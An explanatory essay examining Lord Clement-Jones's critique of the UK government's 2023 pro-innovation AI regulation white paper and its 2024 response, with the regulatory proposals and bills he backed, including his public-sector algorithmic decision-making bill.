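# Lord Clement-Jones's criticism of the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation

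## What the white paper proposed, and who Lord Clement-Jones is

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper on how it meant to regulate artificial intelligence. British ministers use white papers to explain a policy, often ahead of a bill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry then seven weeks old, wrote this one. Under its plan, Parliament would pass no AI law for the time being. Existing regulators would instead apply five general principles to AI, using the powers they already had.

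Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords (the unelected upper chamber of Parliament), became a persistent critic of the plan and wanted binding rules. Much of the argument that followed depends on what the plan required, which is easy to overstate or understate.

### Policy from 2017 to 2022

By Clement-Jones's account, British AI policy began well. In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the AI industry for the government. They mainly wanted the industry to grow, and recommended more training places, easier data sharing and an AI Council to advise ministers. Regulation was a minor theme, but they did want the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, on how organisations should explain decisions that AI makes.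 The two bodies later published guidance on this, which the government cited in the white paper as a sign that regulators were already at work.

The government also set up the AI Council, which advised on the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan. Ministers gave governance a higher priority than before, making it one of the strategy's three main strands, alongside investment and the spread of AI through the economy. They also promised to publish a position on regulation.

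The UK government set out that position in July 2022 in *Establishing a pro innovation approach to regulating AI*. Nadine Dorries, then the minister for digital policy, called it "emerging thinking" and said a white paper would follow later that year, but it did not appear until March 2023. The July paper already contained the white paper's main choices: a framework without legal force, principles that applied across industries, existing regulators in charge and a small layer of co-ordination. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded over ten weeks. Many asked for much stronger central co-ordination, and the government agreed. Some also wanted the principles to mention human rights explicitly, but the government declined, saying that regulators already had to follow human rights law.

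### How the scheme was meant to work

DSIT described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. AI systems learn patterns from data and may draw inferences their programmers never planned, which makes their reasoning hard to explain. Some can also make decisions without a person's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. DSIT saw no need for a tighter legal definition because it was not writing legal rules that would depend on one.

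The department also chose to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. It gave the example of critical infrastructure, a sensitive sector where software that spots surface scratches on machinery still carries little risk. Similarly, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs lighter regulation than one that helps to diagnose patients. DSIT therefore decided not to assign a fixed level of risk to any sector or type of system, and left the relevant regulator to judge the risk of each use.

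What regulators were to apply in making it were the five principles, which build on a set that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, had already agreed:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when, how and why an organisation is using AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
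- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in markets.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee their AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility from design through to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, "where appropriate", to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

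Each sector regulator, such as the medicines or financial regulator, would decide which of the principles mattered in its field and what they meant there. It would publish guidance on how they fitted with the law it already enforced, and write joint guidance with other regulators where their remits overlapped.

DSIT illustrated this with an imaginary recruitment firm that uses AI to shortlist candidates from their application forms. Such a tool may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to hire in the past. No single body covers the whole problem, so the government would support and encourage the equality regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write guidance together. They might tell the firm what to disclose to candidates, how to test for bias and how to let a rejected candidate complain. The example also shows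 the scheme's weak point, since nothing in it required the three bodies to write any guidance.

The central function, a team inside government with no statutory powers, would coordinate the framework. It would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, look out for new ones, and evaluate whether the framework was working. It would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, advise businesses and the public, support trials of new products under regulators' supervision, and keep British practice compatible with other countries' rules. If no regulator's remit covered a serious risk, the team would identify possible remedies, such as changing a remit, but ministers or Parliament would have to act on them. DSIT planned to publish a draft risk register and a first evaluation a year or more after the white paper, and left open whether an independent body should eventually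 take over the team's work.

The UK government acknowledged that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fitted this design badly. Because such models serve so many purposes, they were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit, and a defect in one could spread quickly to every product built on it. DSIT nevertheless judged specific regulation premature. It planned to monitor the models closely and raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, measured by the computing power used to train them.

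### What was binding and what was not

Existing laws applied to AI before and after the white paper, which added no legal obligations. A lender whose software discriminated by race could breach the Equality Act 2010, for example, and data protection law governed the use of personal data in AI systems.

| Part of the scheme | Legal force in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Existing law on equality, data protection, product safety, consumer rights and finance | Binding, as before |
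| The five principles | None, for companies or for regulators |
| Regulators' guidance on the principles | DSIT expected it, but no new law required regulators to write it |
| The central function | No statutory powers |
| Duty to have due regard to the principles | None yet; it would bind regulators only |
| New rights, routes to redress or rules on liability | None |

DSIT also ruled out a new AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and conflict with the existing ones, and had no plans to extend any regulator's remit. *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), the UK government's guide for regulators, described the principles as voluntary and left each regulator to decide how to consider them.

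The only legislation the white paper anticipated was a duty on regulators to have due regard to its principles. Ministers expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without it. The duty would have required a regulator only to show that it had taken the principles into account, and the regulator could then have concluded that its sector needed no action on one or more of them. The duty would not have applied to companies.

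The duty still mattered because some regulators had told the UK government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. Regulators get their powers from statute, and one that acts outside its legal purposes risks a challenge in court. The duty would have allowed those regulators to consider the principles, as well as putting pressure on them to do so.

### The government response of February 2024

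The government consulted on the white paper until June 2023 and received 409 written responses. It replied on 6 February 2024 in a second document with the same main title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Most of those who answered the question about the duty to have due regard supported the duty, and around a third argued for further, targeted legal measures. Most respondents also thought existing routes to redress for harm from AI were inadequate.

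Ministers confirmed the scheme regardless. The principles would still have no legal force, and the duty would remain "under review". But the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' skills and tools. This was part of a package of more than £100 million, which the government's accompanying press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, presented as support for both regulation and research. The white paper had suggested a shared pool of AI experts for regulators to draw on. Most respondents liked that idea, but regulators wanted expertise in their own fields and help that respected their independence, so the government promised to design a different way of spending the money.

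Ministers also asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Each plan was to cover the regulator's steps in line with the white paper, the AI risks in its field, how its current skills compared with those it needed, and its work for the coming year. The government collected the replies on a page titled *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) on 1 May. It intended to use them to help decide whether the duty was necessary.

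Meanwhile DSIT had recruited a team to assess risks across the economy, the first working part of the central function. It promised to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by the spring, and to review gaps in regulators' powers. It also made an existing transparency standard compulsory for government departments, which would have to publish information about how and why they use algorithms in decision-making. This was an internal government instruction and did not bind private companies.

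The main change concerned the most powerful general-purpose models. The government conceded that regulating by context might miss significant risks from these models and leave their developers unaccountable. It expected every country to need binding measures eventually, and outlined possible British ones. These would apply to a small number of developers, whom the government would identify by the computing power used to build their models and by tests of what the models could do. Those developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks in prescribed ways or meet standards of corporate governance.

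But there was no bill and no date for legislation. The government wrote that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Ministers first wanted to be satisfied that existing safeguards were no longer enough, that not all developers would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and that current legal powers could not deal with the risk. They also wanted to be confident that a new law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. Any such law would have been narrow, leaving an employer using AI to sift applications, or a bank using it to score loans, under existing law and the voluntary principles.

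### Clement-Jones's roles and interests

Clement-Jones has sat in the Lords since 1998 and has worked on AI policy there since 2017. He chaired the cross-party House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2018 report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, the committee advised against blanket AI-specific regulation at that stage and thought sector regulators were best placed to judge what their own industries needed. The government proposed something close to this five years later, so Clement-Jones's criticism of the white paper doesn't come from a long-standing wish for a single AI law.

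He also co-founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal forum for members of both Houses, and has co-chaired it since 2017, according to Connected Places Catapult's profile, *The Lord Tim Clement-Jones CBE*. He later prompted and sat on a Lords inquiry into AI in weapons systems, which reported in December 2023.

According to the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page, Lord Clement-Jones became Liberal Democrat spokesperson for science, innovation and technology in the Lords on 20 February 2023, after nearly six years as the party's digital spokesperson there. The white paper appeared about five weeks later. An opposition spokesperson in the Lords can question ministers, put the party's case in debates, and propose amendments or a private member's bill (a bill from a member who is not a minister, which rarely becomes law without government support), but runs no department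 and cannot make government policy.

Outside Parliament, Clement-Jones is a paid adviser on AI policy and regulation to DLA Piper, an international law firm. He was its London managing partner from 2011 to 2016, then a partner, and has been a consultant since 2018, according to the UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* page. His declaration of the interest appears in the UK Parliament's *Interests declared by members of the Special Public Bill Committee*, for a bill on electronic trade documents. He declared it again in the Lords on 16 July 2026 before asking ministers about AI legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones*. The connection is relevant to a campaign for more regulation because law firms sell advice on it. But the clients who buy that advice include companies that would have to bear the cost of new rules, so the connection could also give him a reason to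 oppose them.

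## Lord Clement-Jones's case against the white paper

Clement-Jones first set out his criticism at length in *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*, a PoliticsHome article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*. He must have written it around the start of April 2023, because he discusses the white paper of 29 March and says an open letter on AI from late March appeared "last week".

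He raised the subject again in the Lords, in a question to a minister on 26 June 2023 and in speeches on 24 July 2023 and 22 March 2024. Much of the July speech repeats the April article almost word for word, but he changed a few phrases, and some of the changes make his case easier to defend.

### What he accepted

Clement-Jones agreed with much of the government's diagnosis of AI's risks and opportunities, approved of its emphasis on public trust and called its approach to defining AI realistic. The government had illustrated the risks with hypothetical cases, such as a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity it has found online. He also supported high-level ethical principles, but told the Lords in July that he did not believe they were enough.

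He did not want AI development to stop either. The open letter had called for a six-month pause, but he quoted only its warning about risk and its demand for faster work on governance. In CXOTalk's *Responsible AI, Public Policy, and Social Impact* (2023), an interview published on 21 July, he said he did not accept the case for a moratorium and compared AI to electricity and the printing press.

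Clement-Jones agreed with the government's account of the problem, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss. The government had written that a "complex patchwork" of law governed AI and that some risks fell between regulators. It had also reported industry's concern that the lack of cross-cutting AI regulation created uncertainty and could undermine confidence. Clement-Jones could accept all of this and still ask why the government proposed principles that no company had to follow.

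### Principles without enforcement

In the April article he described the scheme as "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles". He pointed out, correctly, that regulators would get no new enforcement powers and that developers would have no obligation to adopt technical standards. The government planned for regulators to encourage companies to use standards on matters such as bias and risk management.

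He was blunter in February 2024, when ministers confirmed the scheme. In PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, he said the regulators had "no teeth" and that big companies were "not going to worry too much". He called the £100 million package "a drop in the ocean" that did nothing to ensure companies acted. He also doubted that more research would help much, since organisations such as Google DeepMind had already described the risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, made the argument more fully in the same article, saying that only hard rules give companies a reason to comply and regulators the power to act.

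"Toothless" is a fair description of the principles, but it is less fair to the regulators, who kept their existing powers. The government expected regulators to work the principles into their investigations and enforcement where they could. But regulators could not act against a company merely for ignoring a principle, for example by failing to explain a decision when no law required an explanation.

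In his article and both speeches, Clement-Jones also left out the planned duty to have due regard to the principles. Someone who had read only the article would have thought the voluntary stage was the whole plan. In July, however, he called the approach "almost entirely voluntary", which is closer to the white paper's text.

The omission does limited damage to his argument, because the duty would not have applied to companies. It was also more excusable by March 2024. The government had put the duty under review, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary *Artificial intelligence* reported the outcome under the heading "No statutory duty".

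### No lead regulator, and gaps between the others

Clement-Jones wrote that, with no lead regulator, the government was relying on the sector regulators to "somehow join the dots". A product can fall under several regulators at once. The government's own example was a hypothetical insurer that uses AI to set prices and has to consider data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law. If each regulator explains what "fairness" means in its own field, the insurer may receive several answers, with nobody to decide between them.

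He was a little unfair here, since the central function was supposed to find such conflicts and work with regulators to resolve them. In March 2024 he acknowledged the plan for "a central body of some kind". But without statutory powers it could only persuade, so his complaint that nobody was in charge still holds.

He also objected that AI would escape oversight in fields with no regulator of their own. In April he called the white paper "a complete failure to oversee AI development with no new regulator". By 24 July he had narrowed this to a complete failure to regulate AI development "where there is no regulator", according to *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The second version is more accurate but still too strong, because equality and data protection law apply in most industries, including those that no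 specialist body supervises.

This objection reflects a disagreement about what to regulate. The government wanted to regulate each use of AI in its own setting. Clement-Jones argued that AI systems need to be transparent, explainable, accurate and free from bias wherever organisations use them, whether or not the sector has a regulator. He said there was "no recognition" of this in the white paper. That is an overstatement, because the paper's five principles cover much the same ground and were meant for every sector, although the government decided not to make them binding.

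In the debate of 22 March 2024 on an AI bill introduced by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond, Lord Young of Cookham gave a better illustration of the gaps than any Clement-Jones had given. According to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), the official record, Young said he had searched the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, and never found one. In education, his example, the Department for Education is responsible for schools, Ofsted inspects them, Ofqual deals with exams, and there is also the Office for Students. Young asked who was looking at AI that marks homework or tutors children at home.

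Clement-Jones praised this analysis and added that "there seemed to be no appreciation that there were gaps between regulators". This was wrong, because the government had repeatedly written about such gaps. It gave the example of self-driving vehicles, where road safety rules depend on licensing human drivers and regulators could not solve the problem alone. Young's complaint was more precise, since ministers knew that gaps existed but had not published a map of them.

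His own examples, from Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), were more persuasive. He said the workplace had no effective regulator, and that neither central nor local government had a mechanism to make public bodies comply. The government had promised to adopt its transparency standard, but people subject to automated decisions by the state still had no public register of the systems involved. In both settings, people may have little choice about whether to deal with the organisation using the AI.

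### Patchy law and unclear liability

The government replied to much of this by saying that existing law already applied to AI. Clement-Jones answered that point in the July speech, but not in the April article. He said existing legal duties were "very patchy". He argued that the Equality Act might cover bias and data protection law might cover problems with data, but nothing obliged developers to build in transparency, explainability and accountability from the start, which he called "ethics by design".

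In a CXOTalk interview published three days earlier, Lord Clement-Jones explained why the timing matters. He argued that nobody can properly question a "black box" system about its decisions "unless you design it ahead of the game". A person who suspects discrimination may have a legal right to complain but no way to find out how the software reached its result. Without that information, the victim cannot prove the case, so a law that only punishes the bad outcome is weaker than it looks.

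He overstated the point about transparency, since data protection law already gave people some rights over automated decisions. In March 2024, he himself accused the government of weakening those rights. But they apply only to decisions that use personal data, and they are much narrower than a general rule that developers must make their systems explainable.

Clement-Jones also saw a gap in the law on liability. In the interview, he imagined a developer who disowns a harmful system by saying it was "running around on its own", and said the law must rule out this defence. He also described British product liability law as "pretty clear", which seems to conflict with his statement to the Lords that liability for the performance of AI systems was "very unclear". The two statements can both be true, because the law may be clear about who is liable for a faulty kettle but much less clear about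 who is liable for a diagnostic system that one company trained, another adapted and a hospital used.

On this point the UK government largely agreed with him. It said that if an automated triage system gave wrong medical advice, uncertainty over liability could make it harder for the patient to obtain redress. It was also unsure whether consumer law would properly protect buyers of AI products. But it thought it was "too soon" to decide who should be liable. It feared that putting the burden on businesses that merely use AI might discourage them from adopting it, while putting too much on the developers of general-purpose models might hold back innovation. Clement-Jones objected to leaving the question open while companies were already selling the systems, though he did not say how he would divide liability between developers and users.

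### Certainty for business, at home and abroad

Clement-Jones thought business would gain from regulation. He told CXOTalk that proportionate rules stimulate innovation because developers who know what the law requires can invest with some confidence. He said most of the technologists he spoke to wanted politicians to "get on with it". In UKTN's *Why AI regulation isn't the enemy of innovation*, a podcast from April 2024, he again argued that rules create certainty and consistency. His argument also rested on public trust, since people who distrust AI will be slower to use it.

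The white paper contains some support for this. In its hypothetical example, an insurer delayed launching an AI product because it could not work out how to comply with the existing patchwork of regulation, and real businesses had asked for more central co-ordination. But Clement-Jones went beyond this evidence in the April article when he moved from co-ordination to a central "compliance mechanism". The government also reported strong industry support for starting without new legal duties, although some businesses wanted it to go further. In July he replaced the phrase with "central co-ordination and oversight", which was much nearer to what businesses had requested and what the government was offering.

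Clement-Jones argued that British developers would face foreign regulation whatever Parliament did. Any company with international ambitions would have to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, then still in preparation. In the United States, it would need to follow the risk management standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to avoid liability. Those standards are voluntary, but he said that Americans set norms through litigation, since people who suffer harm can argue in court that a company should have followed a standard published by a respected body.

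A light British regime would therefore not spare an exporter much work. Britain might also lose investment, because an American company could choose Paris or Berlin and have a larger market close by. Clement-Jones told CXOTalk it would be "crazy" for a country of no more than 70 million people to set completely different rules from the EU. By February 2024 he thought standards were converging under the EU's law and that Britain was "just getting left behind". These arguments don't apply to a company that sells only in Britain, for which the white paper's approach did mean fewer obligations.

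In his April article, Clement-Jones went much too far when he wrote that the government seemed intent on proceeding "entirely without regard to what any other country is doing". The white paper has a whole part on international work, covering the G7, the Council of Europe and talks with the EU and the United States, among others. He could reasonably doubt that this work would be enough. The July speech is better for omitting the accusation.

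### The charge of inconsistency

Within two months of the white paper, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was discussing much larger dangers. On 24 May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats", and presented the white paper as Britain's "agile response". The following week, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak said he wanted to reassure people that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

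Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had meanwhile told a London conference that clear regulation would be critical to the adoption of AI, according to *UK AI Minister Says Regulatory Clarity Critical to AI Adoption* (Yao, 2023). Clement-Jones put these statements together in the Lords on 26 June (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He asked how Camrose would reconcile the white paper's "tentative and voluntary sectoral approach" with a prime minister who said that unregulated AI threatened humanity's existence and who wanted to lead the world in AI safety and regulation. He also asked whether "a screeching U-turn" was in prospect.

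Camrose did not accept the word "tentative". He said the white paper's starting point was to avoid duplicating existing regulators' work or singling out fast-changing technologies, and to remain "agile and adaptive". He did not mention a U-turn or explain how a voluntary scheme would deal with an existential threat. Later in the session, when another peer raised the prospect of AI more intelligent than people, Camrose replied that opinions varied "but the risk is there".

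In his question, Clement-Jones overstated Sunak's reported remarks. In those remarks, Sunak acknowledged public concern about an existential risk and promised to look at it, but he did not say that unregulated AI poses one. Clement-Jones was more careful in July, when he said that Sunak "seems to oscillate between various narratives" and had quickly moved from a voluntary scheme to talk of existential risk.

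The government's position was also less contradictory than he made it sound, because a government can take a danger seriously and still be unsure which law would reduce it. The white paper describes existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of task) as a high-impact but low-probability risk for the central function to monitor.

But monitoring does not restrain anyone, and waiting for evidence is a poor plan when the harm could be irreversible. Clement-Jones told CXOTalk that if governments did not start now, it would be "too late" by the time such AI arrived. The government lent his charge some support in February 2024, when it conceded that binding measures would eventually be necessary, though it offered no bill or date.

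### What had changed by March 2024

By the time of the debate on Lord Holmes's bill, Clement-Jones had been making the same central complaint for almost a year, that the regulators had no leader and no new powers and that AI needed common rules across every sector. He now spoke of the government's "timidity" and "minimalist approach" instead of "toothless exhortation".

Lord Clement-Jones had also simplified his charge of inconsistency. Discussing existential risk was one thing, he said, "but going on not to regulate is quite another". Other peers had taken up the charge. According to Hansard, Viscount Chandos called Sunak's position "incoherent" because the prime minister warned of an existential threat while maintaining that no new regulator was needed.

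Clement-Jones's most important additional criticism was that the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would water down people's rights over automated decision-making. This adds to his earlier point about patchy law, because ministers were relying on existing law to protect people from AI while asking Parliament to loosen part of it. He did not make this connection himself.

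He also gave more prominence to writers, musicians and other artists, who were angry that AI developers were using their work without permission. He had already pressed ministers in July 2023 to state clearly that developers needed permission and should pay for licences. This complaint concerned wider government policy, since the white paper expressly left the balance between the rights of content producers and AI developers to separate work on intellectual property.

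## The rules he wanted instead

On 22 March 2024, in the debate on Lord Holmes's bill, Clement-Jones described the system he wanted instead of the white paper's. It would have binding rules for AI in every industry, further rules in some sectors and common technical standards underlying both. This departed from his own committee's 2018 advice.

None of the legislation he backed that year contained the whole system he wanted. He supported Holmes's bill, tried to amend a government data protection bill, and then introduced his own bill, which covered only the public sector.

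### The general model

Clement-Jones wanted "risk-based cross-sectoral regulation" as the foundation, according to Hansard. The general rules would apply whether or not an industry had its own regulator, and they would be stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. They would bind both developers and adopters, the organisations that put AI to use, because each controls different risks. For example, a developer can correct flaws in training data that a hospital has never seen, but it can't stop the hospital's staff from following the system's advice blindly.

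Sectors such as financial services would have specific rules on top of the general ones. A bank that scores loan applications, for example, would have to meet the general rules and any that the financial regulator added.

Both sets of rules would rely on common standards for assessing risk, auditing systems and monitoring them in use. Clement-Jones wanted countries to agree on these, along with standards for testing, ethical design and consumer assurance. He thought they would help business "irrespective of the level of obligation to adopt them" in each country. A developer could therefore use the same bias test in Britain and the EU even if one required more by law than the other. He saw a role here for the British Standards Institution and for the Alan Turing Institute's AI Standards Hub.

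He also asked for explicit legislation on live facial recognition and other biometric surveillance by public bodies, and for "personality rights" to protect artists, writers and performers.

Clement-Jones was wrong to say that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended his combination of general and sectoral rules in an interim report. In that report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), the MPs called a sectoral approach "a sensible starting point" and used the term "risk-based" only for the EU's draft law. They asked the government to check whether any regulators needed new powers, and suspected that the central function would have to be stronger. They also wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament, but the only content they specified was the duty to have due regard to the five principles.

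The committee did agree with him that a law was urgent. It warned that if ministers missed that session, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, by which time the EU's rules might have become the default. But it wanted a much smaller law than he did. The mistake is a little surprising, since he had contributed evidence to the inquiry, according to *UK Parliamentary Committee sets the stage for the future of artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023).

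His model also lacked most of what someone drafting a law would need. He didn't say how many levels of risk there would be, which uses would fall into each or who would decide. He set no penalties and named no body to enforce the general rules, although the lack of a lead regulator was one of his main complaints about the white paper. He also didn't propose particular rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whereas ministers had outlined possible duties for those models' developers in February 2024. A short speech on someone else's bill left little room for such detail, but his own bill had the same gaps.

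### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. Clement-Jones called it "an important stake in the ground" and "a really good start". He wanted Parliament to pass it and then build on it.

The bill's main proposal was an AI authority. Holmes told the Lords that this would not be a "huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard. It would assess whether existing regulators and laws could cope with AI, and report the gaps. His example of a gap was a job applicant who is wrongly screened out by an AI system and has nowhere to complain. The bill would also have put many of the white paper's principles into law. Holmes argued that if they were good enough for the white paper, the government should commit to them.

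Other clauses dealt with companies. Each organisation using AI would have an AI responsible officer, who would answer for the safe, ethical and unbiased use of the technology. In a small firm this could be part of someone's job. Developers would have to tell the authority about any third-party data or intellectual property they used in training, and suppliers would have to label products and services that involved AI. The bill also provided for regulatory sandboxes, which Britain had pioneered for financial technology in 2016. In a sandbox, companies try out new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Ministers would set offences and fines later, through regulations.

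The bill would have met several of Clement-Jones's complaints. It would have given someone outside a ministry a legal duty to look for gaps, and placed obligations on companies. But it had no categories of risk, and relied on a general principle of proportionality to keep burdens down.

The bill would also have let a government that disliked it remove much of its substance without passing another Act. In its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much power bills give to ministers, pointed out that ministers could use regulations to rewrite the authority's 11 functions and the bill's 14 principles, or even to dissolve the authority.

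Clement-Jones told the Lords he was "somewhat pessimistic" that ministers would adopt the bill, and they did not. It made no headway in the Commons, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *Could we be even closer to an Artificial Intelligence Bill becoming reality*, and it had not become law when that Parliament ended for the July 2024 general election.

### Amendments to the data protection bill

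The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill offered a better chance of making such rules law, because the government wanted it passed. Clause 14 would have replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with significant effects on people, such as refusals of credit, only in certain cases.

Clement-Jones challenged ministers about this on 4 December 2023, a month after the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He asked why, after that summit, they were weakening "already limited legal safeguards" against automated decisions, and whether this was "perverse even by this Government's standards". Viscount Camrose rejected the word "perverse". According to Parallel Parliament's record, he said the bill turned a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards. Organisations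 would have to tell people about such decisions, and people could ask for a human review.

Camrose described the change accurately, but in doing so he largely conceded the point. Replacing a prohibition with a right to safeguards means the organisation no longer has to show that it may automate the decision. It may usually go ahead, and the person affected has to object.

In January 2024 Clement-Jones gave notice that he would oppose Clause 14 altogether, as UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) records. He also tabled amendments to limit its effects if it stayed. One group would have let ministers add safeguards by regulation but not remove or vary them. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a Labour opposition peer, signed a similar amendment with him.

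Another of his amendments would have made public authorities apply the safeguards whenever automation played a meaningful part in a decision, even if an official made the final choice. The government had already resisted this idea in the Commons. It replied that partly automated decisions already have meaningful human involvement, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023). But that assumes what is in dispute, since an official who approves a computer's recommendations all day without reading the files is not meaningfully involved.

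His most ambitious amendment was a new clause, tabled in February 2024 and set out in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. It would have required public authorities to have due regard to making their automated systems safe, transparent, fair, accountable and open to challenge. Those are the white paper's five principles, to which he added proportionality, human rights, and democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the white paper's planned duty, his would have applied to the bodies using the systems, including private contractors doing public work.

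Because "due regard" is a soft obligation, he added a firmer one. Before using or buying a system, an authority would have had to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, with independent scrutiny of both the system and the assessment. This would have made authorities look for harm in advance. The law reform group JUSTICE and the legal charity Public Law Project argued in their *Briefing on Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making* (2024) that existing law left individuals to suffer harm first and then take on the "confusing and stressful task of challenging it".

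Clement-Jones also wanted to give the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard the force of law. A minister, Sir John Whittingdale, had refused a similar clause in 2023 because the standard was still "maturing" and a statute might freeze it. JUSTICE and Public Law Project answered that the voluntary approach had produced only seven records since 2021, and none from the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions. Clement-Jones tabled weaker versions in case the first failed. The weakest would have let the minister decide whether to make reporting compulsory, but required a minister who decided against it to give Parliament reasons every six months.

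Peers debated his amendments to Clause 14 on 27 March 2024, according to Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024). The Lords does not vote in Grand Committee, so he could only have forced a vote at a later stage, for which he had already tabled further amendments. The election came before that stage, and the bill fell along with all his amendments.

### His own bill

On 9 September 2024, two months after Labour took office, Clement-Jones introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill. Its central idea, compulsory impact assessments, was older than the white paper. He had proposed them in November 2021 in another private member's bill, which lapsed after its first reading.

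The new bill applied only to public authorities in England and Wales. Within that limit its scope was wide, according to the text in UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*. It covered any system that informs, recommends or makes an administrative decision about someone using a public service, and so included tools that merely advise an official. It exempted national security and software that only automates a calculation people could do by hand and fully understand, such as a tax formula. The main duties were these:

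- Clause 3: before deploying a system, the authority completes an algorithmic impact assessment, including a test for bias and outside scrutiny of the system's accuracy. It publishes the result within 30 days and updates the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes.
- Clause 4: before using or buying a system, it completes a transparency record that explains how the system works, why the authority wants it and how people will oversee it.
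- Clause 5: it gives notice on a public register that it uses the system, gives the people affected a personalised explanation of decisions, and audits the system regularly.
- Clauses 6 and 7: it trains its staff and ensures that they have the authority to challenge the system's output. It normally keeps logs for five years, and these show whether officials followed the system's recommendations.
- Clause 8: it may not use a system if contracts, trade secrets or technical barriers prevent proper scrutiny.
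- Clause 9: the government ensures that people can challenge decisions through an independent dispute resolution service.

The bill contained no penalties and assigned no regulator to enforce it. It set no fixed tiers of risk, although ministers were to design the assessments so that oversight matched the risk of each use. Only Clause 8 covered the most powerful models. It required authorities to ask suppliers for evaluation results, including those for any large general-purpose model inside the product. The bill also did not specify whether the dispute service could overturn a decision.

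### A benefit claim under each scheme

Citing the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, Clement-Jones told the Lords that councils' algorithms had secretly given fraud scores to 540,000 benefit applicants (Hansard, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024). He added that a flawed algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants.

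To see what his bill would have changed, suppose a council buys software that scores new housing benefit claims for likely fraud. One claimant gets a high score because she has moved house four times in two years. An officer sees the score, holds up her claim and asks for more documents.

Under the white paper, the council has no duty to follow the five principles. The Information Commissioner's Office might publish guidance on fraud scoring, but the scheme doesn't require it to. Equality law forbids unlawful discrimination, and data protection law requires the council to handle her data fairly and to assess high-risk processing in advance. But the safeguards for automated decisions probably don't help her, because an officer made the decision. The transparency standard is compulsory for government departments but not for councils. She can complain about the delay, but may never learn that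 a score caused it.

Under Clement-Jones's bill, the council must test the software for bias before using it, which might reveal that it penalises people in insecure housing. If the supplier won't allow the scrutiny, the council can't use the product. The claimant can find the system on a public register and is entitled to an explanation of her case. Officers are trained to question the score, and the log shows whether they ever do. If the claimant still thinks the decision is wrong, she can go to the dispute service.

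The bill would have helped people less if their council already owned the software. On its most natural reading, it covered only systems that authorities developed or bought at least six months after it passed, so many of the tools Clement-Jones complained about might not have been covered. A council that skipped the assessment would also have faced no fine, so someone would have had to take the council to court.

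### Objections and answers

The Lords debated the bill on 13 December 2024. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, asked why it left out private employers, who also use software to hire, manage and fire people. Clement-Jones replied that if the government had reservations about his "limited Bill", it would have more about a broader one. This tactical answer explains why the bill was so much narrower than his general model.

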